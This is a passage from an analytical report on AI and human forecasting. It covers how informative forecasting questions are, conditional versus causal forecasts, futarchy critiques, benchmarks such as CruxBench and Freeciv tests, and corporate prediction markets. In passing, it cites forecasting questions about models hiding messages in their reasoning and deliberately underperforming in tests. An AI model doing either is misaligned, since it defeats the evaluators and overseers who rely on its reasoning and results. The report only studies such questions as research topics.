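which is 1 at 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. If $U$ is the big question and $c$ is the event in the smaller one, the value of the smaller question is

$$H(P(U))-P(c)\,H(P(U\mid c))-P(\text{not }c)\,H(P(U\mid \text{not }c)).$$

FRI divides this by $H(P(U))$ to get the share of uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. By this measure, the ministry's \$3 million forecast removes about 14% of its uncertainty about the shortage.

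None of FRI's questions removed that much, by the superforecasters' average ratings. The top one, at 6.3%, was whether by 2050 AI systems would unintentionally kill more than a million people without the world's response noticeably reducing the risk of a repeat. The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. The highest-rated of these, on whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI, removed 0.28%. Among questions settling by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions settling later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

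The popular questions were easy to beat, since nobody had written them to shed light on extinction. The averages can also depend heavily on one person's rating. One of the highest-rated questions, about AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of banking, voting or travel, was rated as removing 3.55% of the uncertainty on average, but one superforecaster's rating was about 25% and the other seven averaged roughly 0.5%. All of the scores rest on people's guesses about how they would change their minds, and nobody can begin to check those guesses until the first questions resolve.

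The best question also depends on whose belief it is meant to change. The experts put the risk of extinction at about 17% on average and the superforecasters at 0.25%. For the experts, the most informative question was whether the world would still lack a highly capable AI system with good evidence of alignment in 2070. It removed 14.7% of their uncertainty and 0.37% of the superforecasters'. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that people who disagree often see the world differently, so asking them all about the same list of events may miss the reason they disagree.

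An institution with a decision to make shouldn't rely on this measure alone, because a question can change a belief a lot without changing what anyone does. The table compares three forecasts the ministry might buy, each averaging 8%.

| Possible forecasts of the loss | Uncertainty removed | Value to the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (three times in ten) or 2.9% | 0.055 bits | \$3 million |
| 9.9% (four times in five) or 0.4% | 0.022 bits | nothing |
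| 11% (half the time) or 5% | 0.009 bits | \$500,000 |

The middle forecast removes more than twice as much uncertainty as the last one, but never crosses 10%. FRI's measure suits the early stage of a problem, when nobody knows what the options are. Once the options and their costs are known, the ministry's calculation is better.

### How well AI systems find the questions

FRI's method took 24 interviews and a team of question writers, which few institutions would pay for. McCaslin and her colleagues suggest that language models could do part of the work. In early 2026, Phillips had a system attempt most of the work. He concluded from this experiment that his public forecasting service was feasible with human guidance.

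Phillips began with twelve broad questions about AI strategy, such as whether AI will lead to an extreme concentration of power and wealth. His system broke each into narrower questions, and those into questions precise enough to forecast. For each broad question, he picked the three most promising forecasting questions, based on how interesting they were and how good their resolution criteria were. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus then wrote ten research subquestions for each of the resulting thirty-six questions. He chose the five most interesting sets and had agents research all fifty subquestions. Another agent filled in missing information, and a simple prompt turned the research into forecasts.

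Phillips scored each stage out of ten. Ten meant current models could do the job as they were, five meant they would need a lot of custom engineering, and zero meant trying was a waste of time.

| Task | Mark |
|---|---|
| Finding important questions about the future | 9 |
| Finding measurable proxies for them | 6.5 |
| Writing good research subquestions | 7.5 |
| Researching the subquestions | 7 |
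| Forecasting from the evidence | 6.5 |

These marks are one author's impressions, which is how he presents them, and nobody else graded the work. Phillips had also thrown out the weaker questions before the later stages began. Newer models may do better.

The system's failures are more informative than its marks. It often chose deadlines too early for the question to be interesting. One question, for example, was whether researchers would be able to decode messages hidden in a model's reasoning by 2027. It also wrote questions about outdated models and about benchmarks that the best systems had already mastered, and it added needless restrictions, such as requiring that a result come from a major AI company or from the team behind one particular paper. Phillips fixed these faults with a further automated step. Hillebrandt (2026) builds similar checks into a pipeline that turns research papers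 into forecasting questions, with filters for quality and priority and a hostile review of each draft.

Other mistakes were harder to catch. When Phillips asked whether AI would be able to work out what is ethically best before it transformed the world in other ways, the system confused that ability with alignment and had to be prompted to consider philosophy and forecasting. Another question was whether an AI company would report that a model had, without being told to, deliberately underperformed in tests. The forecasting agent gave too much weight to the fact that the UK's AI Security Institute had found no such cases in about 3,000 records. Phillips thought it should have considered how more capable models might behave.

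AI systems are already good at writing questions that can be settled. FutureSearch estimates that the question writer Phillips adapted produces clear, verifiable questions about 96% of the time. Writing informative questions is harder. For *CruxBench*, a benchmark developed partly at FRI, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 293 questions from Polymarket, along with news from before a chosen 30-day period. For each question, a model had to propose a smaller one that would be settled within that period and be informative about the larger one. The researchers then compared the larger question's average market price in the 24 hours before the smaller question was settled with its average in the 24 hours after.

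The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored an average of 0.016 bits. Picking a moment at random scored 0.007, and picking the moment of the largest price change in hindsight scored 0.129. Only three models did significantly better than chance. The hindsight score isn't a realistic target, since some large price changes come from events nobody could have anticipated. Scores correlated strongly with general ability (r = 0.90), and stronger models have come out since, so the gap to the hindsight score has probably narrowed. When the researchers gave three other models the answers to Opus's questions, those models' average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176.

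Small differences in wording greatly affected a question's score. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Opus's question was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, while another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote one on whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. Police arrested two people on October 25 and the price moved sharply, so Opus's question scored 0.135 bits. Charges followed four days later, when traders had already absorbed the news, and DeepSeek's question scored 0.002. A ministry that wants an early warning should likewise ask about the first public sign of trouble, even if a later, more official one would be easier to settle.

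Asking a model which uncertainties matter to its own forecast doesn't work well either. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models forecast 15 Metaculus questions about 30 times each and 59 basketball games nine times each. The researchers compared the forecasts in pairs to find the factual points on which the model had taken different sides, then checked whether a model had named those points in advance. The points named in advance and the points of disagreement overlapped less than they would have if shuffled at random between the two lists. For example, before forecasting whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, a model named the company's cash and borrowing as an important factor, but one of the points on which the forecasts differed was a standard bankruptcy-risk score calculated from the company's accounts.

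An institution can copy this method by running a forecast a dozen times and comparing the reasons. At FutureSearch's default prices, the runs would cost \$24–60. On the Metaculus questions, twelve runs produced about five distinct points of disagreement, few enough for an official to read. But the comparison finds only the points on which the runs differ, so it would miss an assumption that all twelve share, such as that the overseas factory will pass its inspection.

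### When the proxy crowds out the goal

The main objection to this approach is that people end up forecasting what they can measure and neglecting what they care about. Story's leader, for example, wanted to know how worried to be about North Korea and got a question about missile ranges. Tetlock, Mellers and their co-author Peter Scoblic concede that the precision needed to settle a question rules out asking "big" ones.

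For example, the expert who suggested FRI's question about AI systems shutting people out of banking or voting was worried about a disaster followed by an inadequate response. The final version has five precise tests, such as AI systems freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for a year, but none of them requires the response to be inadequate. The question would resolve Yes even if the government reacted quickly and well, which might be a reason to worry less.

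Some subjects also seem to displace others on public forecasting platforms. McCaslin and colleagues classified their own AI questions and those on the platforms by topic. Harm from AI made up 20% of the topics in their set and 7% on the platforms, where the pace of AI progress made up a larger share. Existing platform questions wholly or mostly covered only two of 31 expert suggestions about alignment. Part of this gap may exist because forecasters enjoy questions about AI and chess more than questions about institutional failure.

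One reply is to use many proxies for each outcome. Tetlock proposed clusters of short-term questions whose answers together give evidence about a bigger one. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes an early attempt by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The center started with scenarios for 2025, broke each into trends that would lead to it, and chose several measures for each trend. For rising tension between the US and China, it used trade, visas for Chinese workers with exceptional skills, American public opinion of China, and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace.

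About a thousand registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, could then predict these measures. Page and colleagues compared the crowd's forecast with a projection of the past trend and divided the gap by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, so that gaps in different measures could be compared. The crowd expected trade in 2021 to be \$142 billion below the trend. The interval was \$156 billion wide, which gives a score of 0.9. Visas scored 1.1, public opinion 0.5 and the flights 0, for an average of about 0.6. Giving half the weight to trade and a tenth to the flights raised the average to 0.8.

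Choosing the weights is a judgement that no forecast can settle, but the method makes the weights explicit, so someone who thinks trade is a poor sign of tension can lower its weight and see what changes. Adding proxies helps less when their errors have a common cause. For example, a pandemic could reduce both trade and visas without any change in relations. If each proxy's error has the same variance and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four proxies reduces the error variance by only 37.5%, and no number of proxies can reduce it by more than half. AI makes proxies easy to add, but someone still has to look for ones that would go wrong for different reasons.

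The other option is to forecast the real question even if nobody can ever formally settle it. Phillips deliberately kept some such questions in his experiment, since AI agents don't need a reward tied to the result. But nobody can score these forecasts, so readers have to judge them by the reasons given and by the system's record on similar questions that were settled.

*AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) suggests a compromise, a "resolution council" that would use its own judgement to settle questions with no other source of an answer. FRI's question writers did something similar with expert panels. One question would resolve Yes if at least 60% of a panel agreed that a pathogen capable of threatening human extinction was feasible within 70 years, and at least 30% thought that someone could probably make it for under \$5 million. Panels make it possible to score forecasts on the subject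 that matters, but the scores reward forecasters for predicting the panel's opinion, even when it is wrong.

An institution can also ask for both kinds of forecast. The ministry could request the chance that patients will go without treatment as well as the chance of an official listing. Only the listing forecast can be scored clearly. But if the system gives a listing a low probability and still predicts that many patients will go without the medicine, its explanation may show staff what the official list leaves out.

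## Whether a conditional forecast shows what a policy would do

A health ministry that depends on one overseas factory also wants to know what its own actions would achieve. It could ask a forecaster for the chance of a medicine shortage if it signs a contract with a second factory, and the chance if it doesn't. But ministries tend to sign such contracts when they have reason to worry about supply. An accurate forecaster might therefore give a higher chance of a shortage with the contract than without it, even though the contract would make a shortage less likely.

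The ministry asked for a conditional forecast, the probability of an outcome given that some other event happens. It needed a causal forecast, the probability of the outcome if the ministry itself brings the event about, with prior circumstances held fixed. Statisticians write the two as $P(Y\mid X)$ and $P(Y\mid \operatorname{do}(X))$. They can differ when there is confounding, which means that something else, such as trouble at the overseas factory, influences both the event and the outcome.

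### An election that changes nothing

Suppose the economy is equally likely to be bad or good at the next election. Party A wins 80% of the time when the economy is bad and 20% of the time when it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy has a 70% chance of staying bad, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad.

| Economy at the election | Result for A | Chance of this combination | Chance of a bad economy later |
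|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | wins | 40% | 70% |
| Bad | loses | 10% | 70% |
| Good | wins | 10% | 20% |
| Good | loses | 40% | 20% |

If A wins, the economy was probably bad already, so the chance of a bad economy later is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. If A loses, the chance is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%. A voter could easily conclude that electing A doubles the risk, even though the winner has no effect on the economy.

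Fixing the earlier state of the economy removes the gap. When the economy starts out bad, the later risk is 70% under either party, and when it starts out good, the risk is 20% under either. To get one causal forecast for each party, the forecaster averages those figures using the chance of each starting state before anyone knows who won, which gives 45% for both. In general, if $z$ stands for the background state,

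$$P(Y\mid \operatorname{do}(X))=\sum_z P(Y\mid X,z)\,P(z).$$

The conditional forecast has the same form but uses $P(z\mid X)$, the chance of each state given who won, in place of $P(z)$.

Confounding can also hide a real effect. In an example from *Mantic Monday*, a Democratic president always adds three percentage points more to GDP growth than a Republican would. There is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil before the election, which would raise growth under either party and give the Republicans a 90% chance of winning. Without oil, the race is even. The conditional forecasts are 5.3% growth if the Democrats win and 3.9% if the Republicans do, a gap of 1.4 points, which is less than half of the real effect.

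### Dynomight's case against futarchy

Prices in a conditional prediction market have the same defect. The LessWrong user Anders_H described it in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015). The blogger Dynomight made the argument again in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), decided that the post had convinced almost nobody, and restated the argument more bluntly in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025).

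Dynomight imagines the chair of Tesla's board using two conditional markets on the share price to decide whether to fire Elon Musk. If the price is lower in the market conditional on his firing, that may only be because traders think a falling share price would get him fired. Asking about a dismissal next week and a share price in six months removes most of that problem, because the later price can't cause the earlier dismissal.

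Timing doesn't help with hidden motives. Suppose traders have heard a rumour that the chair wants to ruin Musk. A dismissal would make the rumour more believable, and a chair like that might also damage Tesla. The price conditional on a dismissal could then be low even if every trader thinks a new chief executive would do slightly better than Musk.

Dynomight argues that the problem can remain even if the prices make the decision, so that nobody's motives matter, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that that way is heads. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay \$1 a contract for heads, and refund all bets on the other coin. A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B, because somebody may discover which way it lands before the market closes. Traders who bet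 on B will win if it is found to always land heads, and will get their money back if it is found to always land tails, because its price will then fall and the organisers will flip A.

Someone then ran this as a real market in which the organisers revealed what kind of coin B was a day before closing. Traders priced B well above A before the reveal, but the final prices were right because traders then knew what kind of coin B was. Dynomight replied with a version in which the pricing bias lasts until the market closes. Each day there is a one-in-30 chance that the market closes at once and a one-in-30 chance that the organisers reveal what kind of coin B is.

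Closing and revelation are equally likely to come first. Someone who buys B at price $p$ expects to gain $0.59(1-p)$ if the revelation comes first, because they get a refund if the coin turns out to be tails, and $0.59-p$ if the closing comes first. The average of the two is zero when $p$ is about 74 cents, so the bias raises B's price to that level, and B is chosen if the market closes before anyone learns more. This lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but by the same calculation a coin with a 45% chance of heads would trade at 62 cents and still be chosen over coin A.

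Dynomight also proves that no payout rule can make traders bid their true beliefs if the market always refunds bets when the price ends below some cutoff. Two traders might agree about everything that would happen above the cutoff but disagree about what would happen below it. Both get a refund in the cases where they disagree, so they will pay the same price despite their different beliefs about the option. The theorem does not apply to Chen and colleagues' remedy of choosing at random.

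### Hanson's replies

Hanson accepts the coin examples but disputes how much they matter. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* he points out that in each example traders set a price, new information arrives, and then somebody makes the decision. He has discussed the resulting bias since 1999 and thinks practical versions of futarchy can avoid this sequence. He proposes letting people who know what the decision maker knows trade, and having the decision maker announce the decision shortly before taking it. If nobody knows in advance when the right time to decide will be, a new market can open before each possible date, with "wait" as an option.

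In *Decision Selection Bias* Hanson gives an example of a market whose prices wrongly favor keeping a chief executive. He had to build it as a worst case, in which the decision depends on exactly the facts that traders lack and there is an unlucky relation between the company's value if the executive stays and its value if the executive leaves. Under most of the other relations he tried, prices favored the right choice. He also suggests rejecting at random about 5% of the proposals that a futarchy would otherwise adopt, so that traders can estimate what happens without a change. A reader asked whether the bets would also have to be limited to those random rejections. It seems they would, because otherwise the price would also reflect proposals that were rejected on their merits.

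The two agree on most of the mathematics but disagree about whether institutions can share what they know and then decide at once. A company's board could probably do that when it dismisses someone, but an electorate can't, and an official planning two years ahead wants advice long before the relevant facts come in. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the gap between conditional and causal probabilities is enough by itself to cripple futarchy. Dynomight is milder and wants more conditional markets, provided that people weigh the prices sceptically alongside other evidence, as they would any observational statistic.

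For elections, Alexander suggests in *Mantic Monday* that traders bet today on what the conditional prices will be on the day before the vote. By then everyone will know whether anyone has struck oil, so the gap between the two parties' prices will be three points whether or not someone has. Today's bets on those future prices should come to 6.25% for the Democrats and 3.25% for the Republicans, the true three-point difference. The method still fails if voters know something that traders don't. For example, each voter might notice their own finances improving before any statistic shows it.

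### What AI forecasters could do that markets can't

A user can ask an AI forecaster directly what would happen if one party took power and everything before the election stayed the same, because the forecaster, unlike a market, doesn't need an observable event to settle bets. Alexander put this idea to people at FRI, who were not excited about relying on such a prompt. They pointed out that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional ones.

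The system would list the background facts that might affect both the decision and the outcome. It would forecast the outcome under each option for every combination of those facts, then average the results as in the election example. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, so comparing two options would take 2,048 forecasts. These would cost roughly \$4,000–10,000 at FutureSearch's default price, and a cheaper system could make them for much less. No human team would make that many forecasts. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but of no studies of how well it works.

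Forecasting for many combinations of facts doesn't guarantee a causal answer, because the system also has to measure the right facts. Suppose voters in the election example respond to the real economy, but the forecaster has only an official statistic that is right 80% of the time. Holding the statistic fixed narrows the false gap between the parties from 30 percentage points to 22, and adding a thousand combinations of irrelevant facts wouldn't narrow it further.

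The system also has to leave out facts that the decision could affect. If a party would affect the economy through its tax policy, a forecast that holds post-election taxes fixed will remove part of the effect the user wants to know about. So the background facts should come from before the decision, and choosing them requires understanding what causes what.

Breaking a forecast into conditional steps also may not improve it. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared many prompts on ordinary questions. One prompt, written by a superforecaster, used conditional odds ratios, which measure how much the odds of an event change if something else is true. It made the forecasts worse by about 0.023 on the Brier score, and was the only prompt with a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests. Newer models may handle such instructions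 better.

An institution that asks about its own decision has an easier problem than a trader who bets on someone else's. Tesla's chair could tell a private forecaster what she has heard and why she is considering the dismissal, so the forecaster would not need to treat the dismissal as a clue to her motives. She would be following Hanson's advice about sharing information without having to tell a crowd of traders.

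### Replaying a game with one change

Alexander reports that a year ago FRI found AI systems did worse on conditional questions. He gives no figures, but says it looked as if the models had not fully understood the concept. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement. They wouldn't guess whether current systems are better or worse at this than the average smart person, but they thought the best superforecasters were still ahead. FRI expects to have a better measurement in a few months.

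Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) published figures on a related question in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They used Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which several civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight. In a game, researchers can save the position, change one thing and play on from both versions, whereas in the real world nobody sees what the choice not made would have led to.

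The forecaster reads a report of about 300 lines, with maps, on the state of the game at turn 60, then answers questions about later turns, such as whether a civilisation called Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. For the causal test, the researchers altered the saved game by either switching a civilisation's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury. They asked each model for one forecast without mentioning the change and another that took it into account, and scored both against what happened in the altered game.

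Knowing about the change improved the forecasts of all nine models the researchers compared. The average gain was 0.029–0.057 for the republic and 0.013–0.062 for the gold. The models adjusted in a useful direction, but they could still be badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary version of the republic questions and 0.165 when the researchers added an "if" clause that changed nothing. With the real change, its score rose to 0.360, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The word "if" did not cause the rise, since the score barely moved when the clause changed nothing. If the ordinary score comes from the unaltered game, the model could have gained from knowing about the change and still scored worse, because a sudden change of government may make the rest of the game much harder to predict.

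Lee and colleagues describe these tests as demonstrations. The tests used only two changes and models now about a year old, and the computer-controlled opponents follow fixed rules, unlike real governments. More importantly, the released benchmark doesn't yet include ordinary conditional questions, which ask what tends to happen in games where a civilisation becomes a republic by itself. Such a civilisation may already be doing well, so the answer could differ from the effect of switching a government by hand. A policy maker most needs to know whether a model can distinguish the two, and asking the same model both questions would test this.

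### Forecasts of measured effects

Causal forecasts can be tested in the real world by forecasting the results of randomised trials and scoring those forecasts. Because chance decides who receives the treatment in a trial, the difference between the groups estimates what the treatment caused.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered in advance for their studies and asked them to predict the size of each effect. They had no access to the web, and the results came out after the models' training data ended. Of the 39 papers that passed the initial selection, 37 used some form of randomisation. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The most recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could be tested on 862 of those questions, from 21 papers.

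Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations (SD) to put wages and test scores on the same scale. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, an error of 0.05 SD is 0.75 points.

| Forecast | Median error | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 SD | 0.098 SD | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 SD | 0.122 SD | 0.035 |

Small errors are less impressive when the effects are also small, so a useful comparison is with a forecaster who always predicts no effect. Part of every error comes from chance variation in the trial. Where Vivalt could subtract that part, the mean squared error was 0.0145 for the model and 0.0383 for always predicting zero. Taking square roots, the typical effect was about 0.20 SD and the model's typical error was about 0.12 SD. A ministry with no trial results would learn a lot from such a forecast, but it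 could still fund a programme that has no effect.

The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time did so 75–83% of the time. Errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider. Vivalt suggests using these ranges to decide which trials to run, by picking topics where the forecasts are uncertain and a result could change a policy.

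These findings are the best evidence so far that machines can make useful causal forecasts, but the questions favoured the models in some ways. The study plans were detailed, and models tended to do better with longer plans. Only about a tenth of the 14,103 questions first drafted were included in the main sample, mostly because the papers reported no clearly matching result for the rest. Vivalt can't rule out that a model had seen some findings, though the models still beat the average effect from other papers after she removed up to half of the papers, starting with those they forecast best. Because the models were compared with simple averages, the findings don't show whether an experienced official would have done worse.

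In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts. They had GPT-4 simulate the answers of representative Americans in 70 survey experiments with 469 measured effects, then compared the simulated answers between groups. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. On 606 effects from 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled experts. GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the size of effects, which matters little when choosing the best of several leaflets but a lot when deciding whether a programme is worth its cost.

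A new national law usually applies to everyone at once, which leaves no untreated group to compare, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. Vivalt's 39 papers included only two studies without randomisation, one on banning phones in schools and one on stopping people from buying sugary drinks with US food benefits. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) makes such estimates for five policy changes in the crowdsourced fact-checking system of Weibo, a Chinese social network. A statistical model uses activity before each change to project activity after it, and forecasters predict whether actual activity will be more than 20% above the projection, more than 20% below it or in between. If the projection is wrong, a forecaster who understood the policy perfectly could still lose marks. The 40 questions also come from only five policies, so misjudging one policy could affect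 many answers.

### Distant and rare events

A record of accurate ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years to build, and by then nobody will be using the system that made them. Freeciv provides a quicker, though artificial, test. Lee and colleagues' nine models, making ordinary forecasts, had an average Brier score of 0.205 on questions 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the models' average at both longer distances.

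Short-range skill also did not reliably predict long-range skill. The researchers compared 30 models' rankings in the game with their rankings on ForecastBench's real-world dataset questions. The correlation was 0.63 for game questions 30 turns ahead, fell to a statistically insignificant 0.17 at 150 turns, and rose to 0.48 at 210. A good tournament record is therefore some evidence of long-range skill, but not enough on its own for a buyer to trust a model's long-range forecasts.

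The models especially underestimated the risk of bad outcomes. When they gave a treasury only a 10% chance of falling below a certain level, it did so about half the time on the most distant questions. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models gave worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster but might suddenly change course, a pattern common in finance and epidemics. The model with the best general record may therefore not give a ministry the best estimate of how bad an epidemic could get.

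With enough unrelated questions, some forecasts of rare events can be checked. Suppose a system gives each of 500 events a 0.1% chance. If that is right, there is a 61% chance that none of them happens. If the real chance is 1%, about five should happen, and the chance of seeing none is below 1%. But 500 events are too few to reliably distinguish 0.1% from 0.2%, since there is still a 37% chance of seeing none if the real chance is 0.2%. For a disaster that would cost \$100 billion, the higher chance would double the amount worth paying to prevent it, from \$100 million to \$200 million. These calculations also assume that the events are independent, which bank failures in a financial crisis are not.

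Forecasts of a one-off catastrophe can't be checked against 500 similar events. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) lists methods to encourage truthful long-run forecasts among its projects, but an honest forecaster can still be wrong. FRI's conditional trees rely on people's guesses about how news would change their estimates, and a result that arrives soon can test those guesses. FRI arranged such a test in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result of a randomised trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory work in molecular biology, and to say how different results would change their forecasts of biological risk. The trial can show who predicted its result well and whether they later revised their estimates as they had said they would,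 but not whether their original estimates of the risk were right.

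## Whether firms and governments act on the forecasts they get

An accurate forecast of a policy's effects changes nothing until someone with authority acts on it. The longest record of what organisations do with good forecasts comes from prediction markets that companies ran among their own staff, years before language models could forecast. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied three of the largest, at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a producer of fuels, chemicals and other basic materials. They called Koch "Firm X" in the version published in 2015.

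### Staff markets that beat the experts

Google let all its employees trade in its prediction market, which focused on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, such as finishing a product on time. Ford asked staff in marketing, engineering and design to forecast weekly car sales and to predict which new features focus groups would like. Koch picked 58 people to forecast commodity prices, economic data and political events, and 57 took part. The rewards were small. Google spent \$10,000 a quarter on prizes, and Koch's only reward was publicity for its best traders.

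| Company | Dates | Traders | Market's mean squared error, compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2005–2007 | 1,465 | 27% lower |
| Ford | 2010 | 902 | 26% lower (car sales) |
| Koch | 2008–2013 | 57 | 8–9% lower |

The test was hardest at Ford, which employs experts to forecast sales and plans its production around their forecasts. But there were only 78 forecasts to compare, so the gap between the market and the experts could be chance (p = 0.104). At Google and Koch, Cowgill and Zitzewitz inferred the "expert forecast" from the ranges or cutoffs chosen by whoever set up each market, and that person may not have tried as hard as a professional forecaster would.

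Ford's experts also knew things that its traders didn't. The combination of market and expert forecasts that best fitted actual sales gave the market's forecast a weight of 0.67 and the experts' 0.38. A company that buys machine forecasts might likewise do better by combining them with its experts' forecasts than by replacing the experts.

The markets' clearest bias was optimism. At Google, prices for good outcomes were about ten percentage points too high on average, mainly because of markets on whether projects would finish on time. Employees working on a project, and their friends, tended to bet on its success, while more experienced traders bet against such optimism. Prices for good outcomes also rose by three or four points on days when Google's shares gained 2%. These biases had mostly disappeared by the end of the period studied. An AI forecaster has no stake in a project's success,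 but it may have to rely on information from people who do.

### What managers did with the forecasts

A Google executive told a company-wide meeting that the firm had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior leader for a new project, and that the staff prediction market had forecast this. Google then changed its plans for the team and the kind of candidate it wanted, and made the hire that quarter. The market may have helped prompt the change, but six failures in a row would have worried most managers anyway.

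Ford announced in 2011 that it had rejected a bike carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner because of trading in its features market. In the two weeks of trading that Cowgill and Zitzewitz could check, the features market was the least accurate of the markets they studied. Features with mixed support among employees seem never to have won over the focus groups. Because the market's errors were optimistic, a low price was probably an even worse sign for a feature than it looked.

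Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four other companies where senior managers had a market closed or restricted after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known failure, which they were not free to name. They suggest that executives may not want anyone to measure a project's quality before its launch, or may already know about the trouble and want to keep the rest of the staff from becoming discouraged. They add that evidence that a major project is failing may count as inside information, which could force a listed company to restrict its employees' share trading or warn investors early. Google avoided markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue.

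A machine forecast that only three directors see would avoid some of these problems, because it wouldn't spread bad news through the company. But the directors could ignore it more easily, since nobody else would know about it.

Companies have dropped prediction markets even when the markets forecast well. Information Transfer Economics (2015), a blog, reports that when another economist said corporate markets work well, Hanson replied that it depends what "worked" means, since the companies had discontinued them. According to *Mantic Monday*, Google's first market wound down because its founders left and nobody really knew what to do with it. Employees started a second one, Gleangen, in 2020. *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024), by Dan Schwarz, reports that staff made plenty of predictions, but it was again hard to turn them into something decision makers could act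 on.

None of this shows how often a forecast improves a decision. Cowgill and Zitzewitz hoped to find out by randomly choosing which of Google's goals would get a prediction market, but calculated that Google had too few goals. A trial would need nearly 400 goals in each group, for example, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of goals met. Google ran 270 markets in two and a half years, and a third of them were for fun. Because machine forecasts are cheap, a group of companies could run such a trial across thousands of goals.

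### Who uses machine forecasts

Companies that sell machine forecasts have published much more about accuracy than about their customers. No named customer of Mantic, FutureSearch, Preseen or Hypermind appears to have publicly confirmed that a machine forecast changed a decision.

The closest evidence of real use concerns Preseen. In *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, Agarwal (2026) says the company has pilots under way at a global financial data and media company, a major asset manager and some of the world's largest hedge funds. Agarwal led the investment in Preseen and doesn't name the clients. A pilot shows only that a client is curious enough to try the product.

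Mantic launched publicly in August 2025. UKTN (2025) reported the company's view that expert human forecasting had yet to really inform the strategy of major companies and governments, partly because of concerns about reliability. Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) lists the trading firm DRW among Mantic's investors, but this doesn't show that DRW uses the forecasts. Mantic offers its forecasts to executives, traders and policymakers, and illustrates them with tournament questions. In one, it gave the British finance app Revolut a 5% chance of getting its full banking licence by late July 2025, when the Metaculus crowd still gave it 52%. Revolut didn't get the licence in time. A rival bank could have used that forecast, but Mantic doesn't say that anyone did.

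Hypermind, an older forecasting company, says its "Forecasting Machine" gives every decision maker access to good forecasts, but doesn't name any who use it. FutureSearch's Schwarz describes what he expects AI forecasts to replace, but names no customers in his interview with Collier in *Behind the scenes*.

Bridgewater built its forecaster and is likely to use it. Given Alur and colleagues' results, the forecasts could plausibly help an investor, but an accuracy score can't show whether anyone at the firm traded differently because of them.

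Investors' silence is weak evidence that they don't use the forecasts, because a fund that profits from one has a strong reason not to disclose it. Manufacturers and ministries have less reason for secrecy. Sellers would also gain a lot from a customer who publicly described a success, so the lack of such customers suggests that documented successes are still rare, though most of these products are very new.

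The clearest cases of people acting on forecasts involve individuals who could decide alone. A trader whom Agarwal identifies as Preseen's co-founder Theo Summer made nearly \$2 million on Kalshi. Schwarz told Collier that he first learned about COVID-19 from human forecasts on Metaculus in February 2020 and changed important personal plans because of them. Each would have borne the loss if the forecast had been wrong. A department head, by contrast, has to persuade colleagues and may get more blame for an unusual decision that fails than for a conventional one.

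Some governments use AI for forecasting, though mostly for quantities with long records. *How Israel's Ministry of Finance transformed tax revenue forecasting with AI*, published by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a system that compares several ways of modelling the ministry's revenue, which is about \$160 billion a year. A 1% error would be \$1.6 billion, so better forecasts could matter a great deal to borrowing and spending. But AWS helped build the system, so this too is a seller's account. It is about helping economists forecast better and faster, which may or may not have led to a different budget.

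An October 2025 notice on the British government's procurement site, Contracts Finder (2025), invited suppliers to submit AI tools for forecasting budgets and staffing. Officials planned to test the tools and list the approved ones in a catalogue for public bodies. Hunt (2026), in *UK government to use AI to improve global preparation for climate shocks*, reports that the Foreign Office and the Met Office, the national weather service, will work together on AI weather forecasts for other countries. Neither scheme covers the one-off political and policy questions for which the newer systems are best known.

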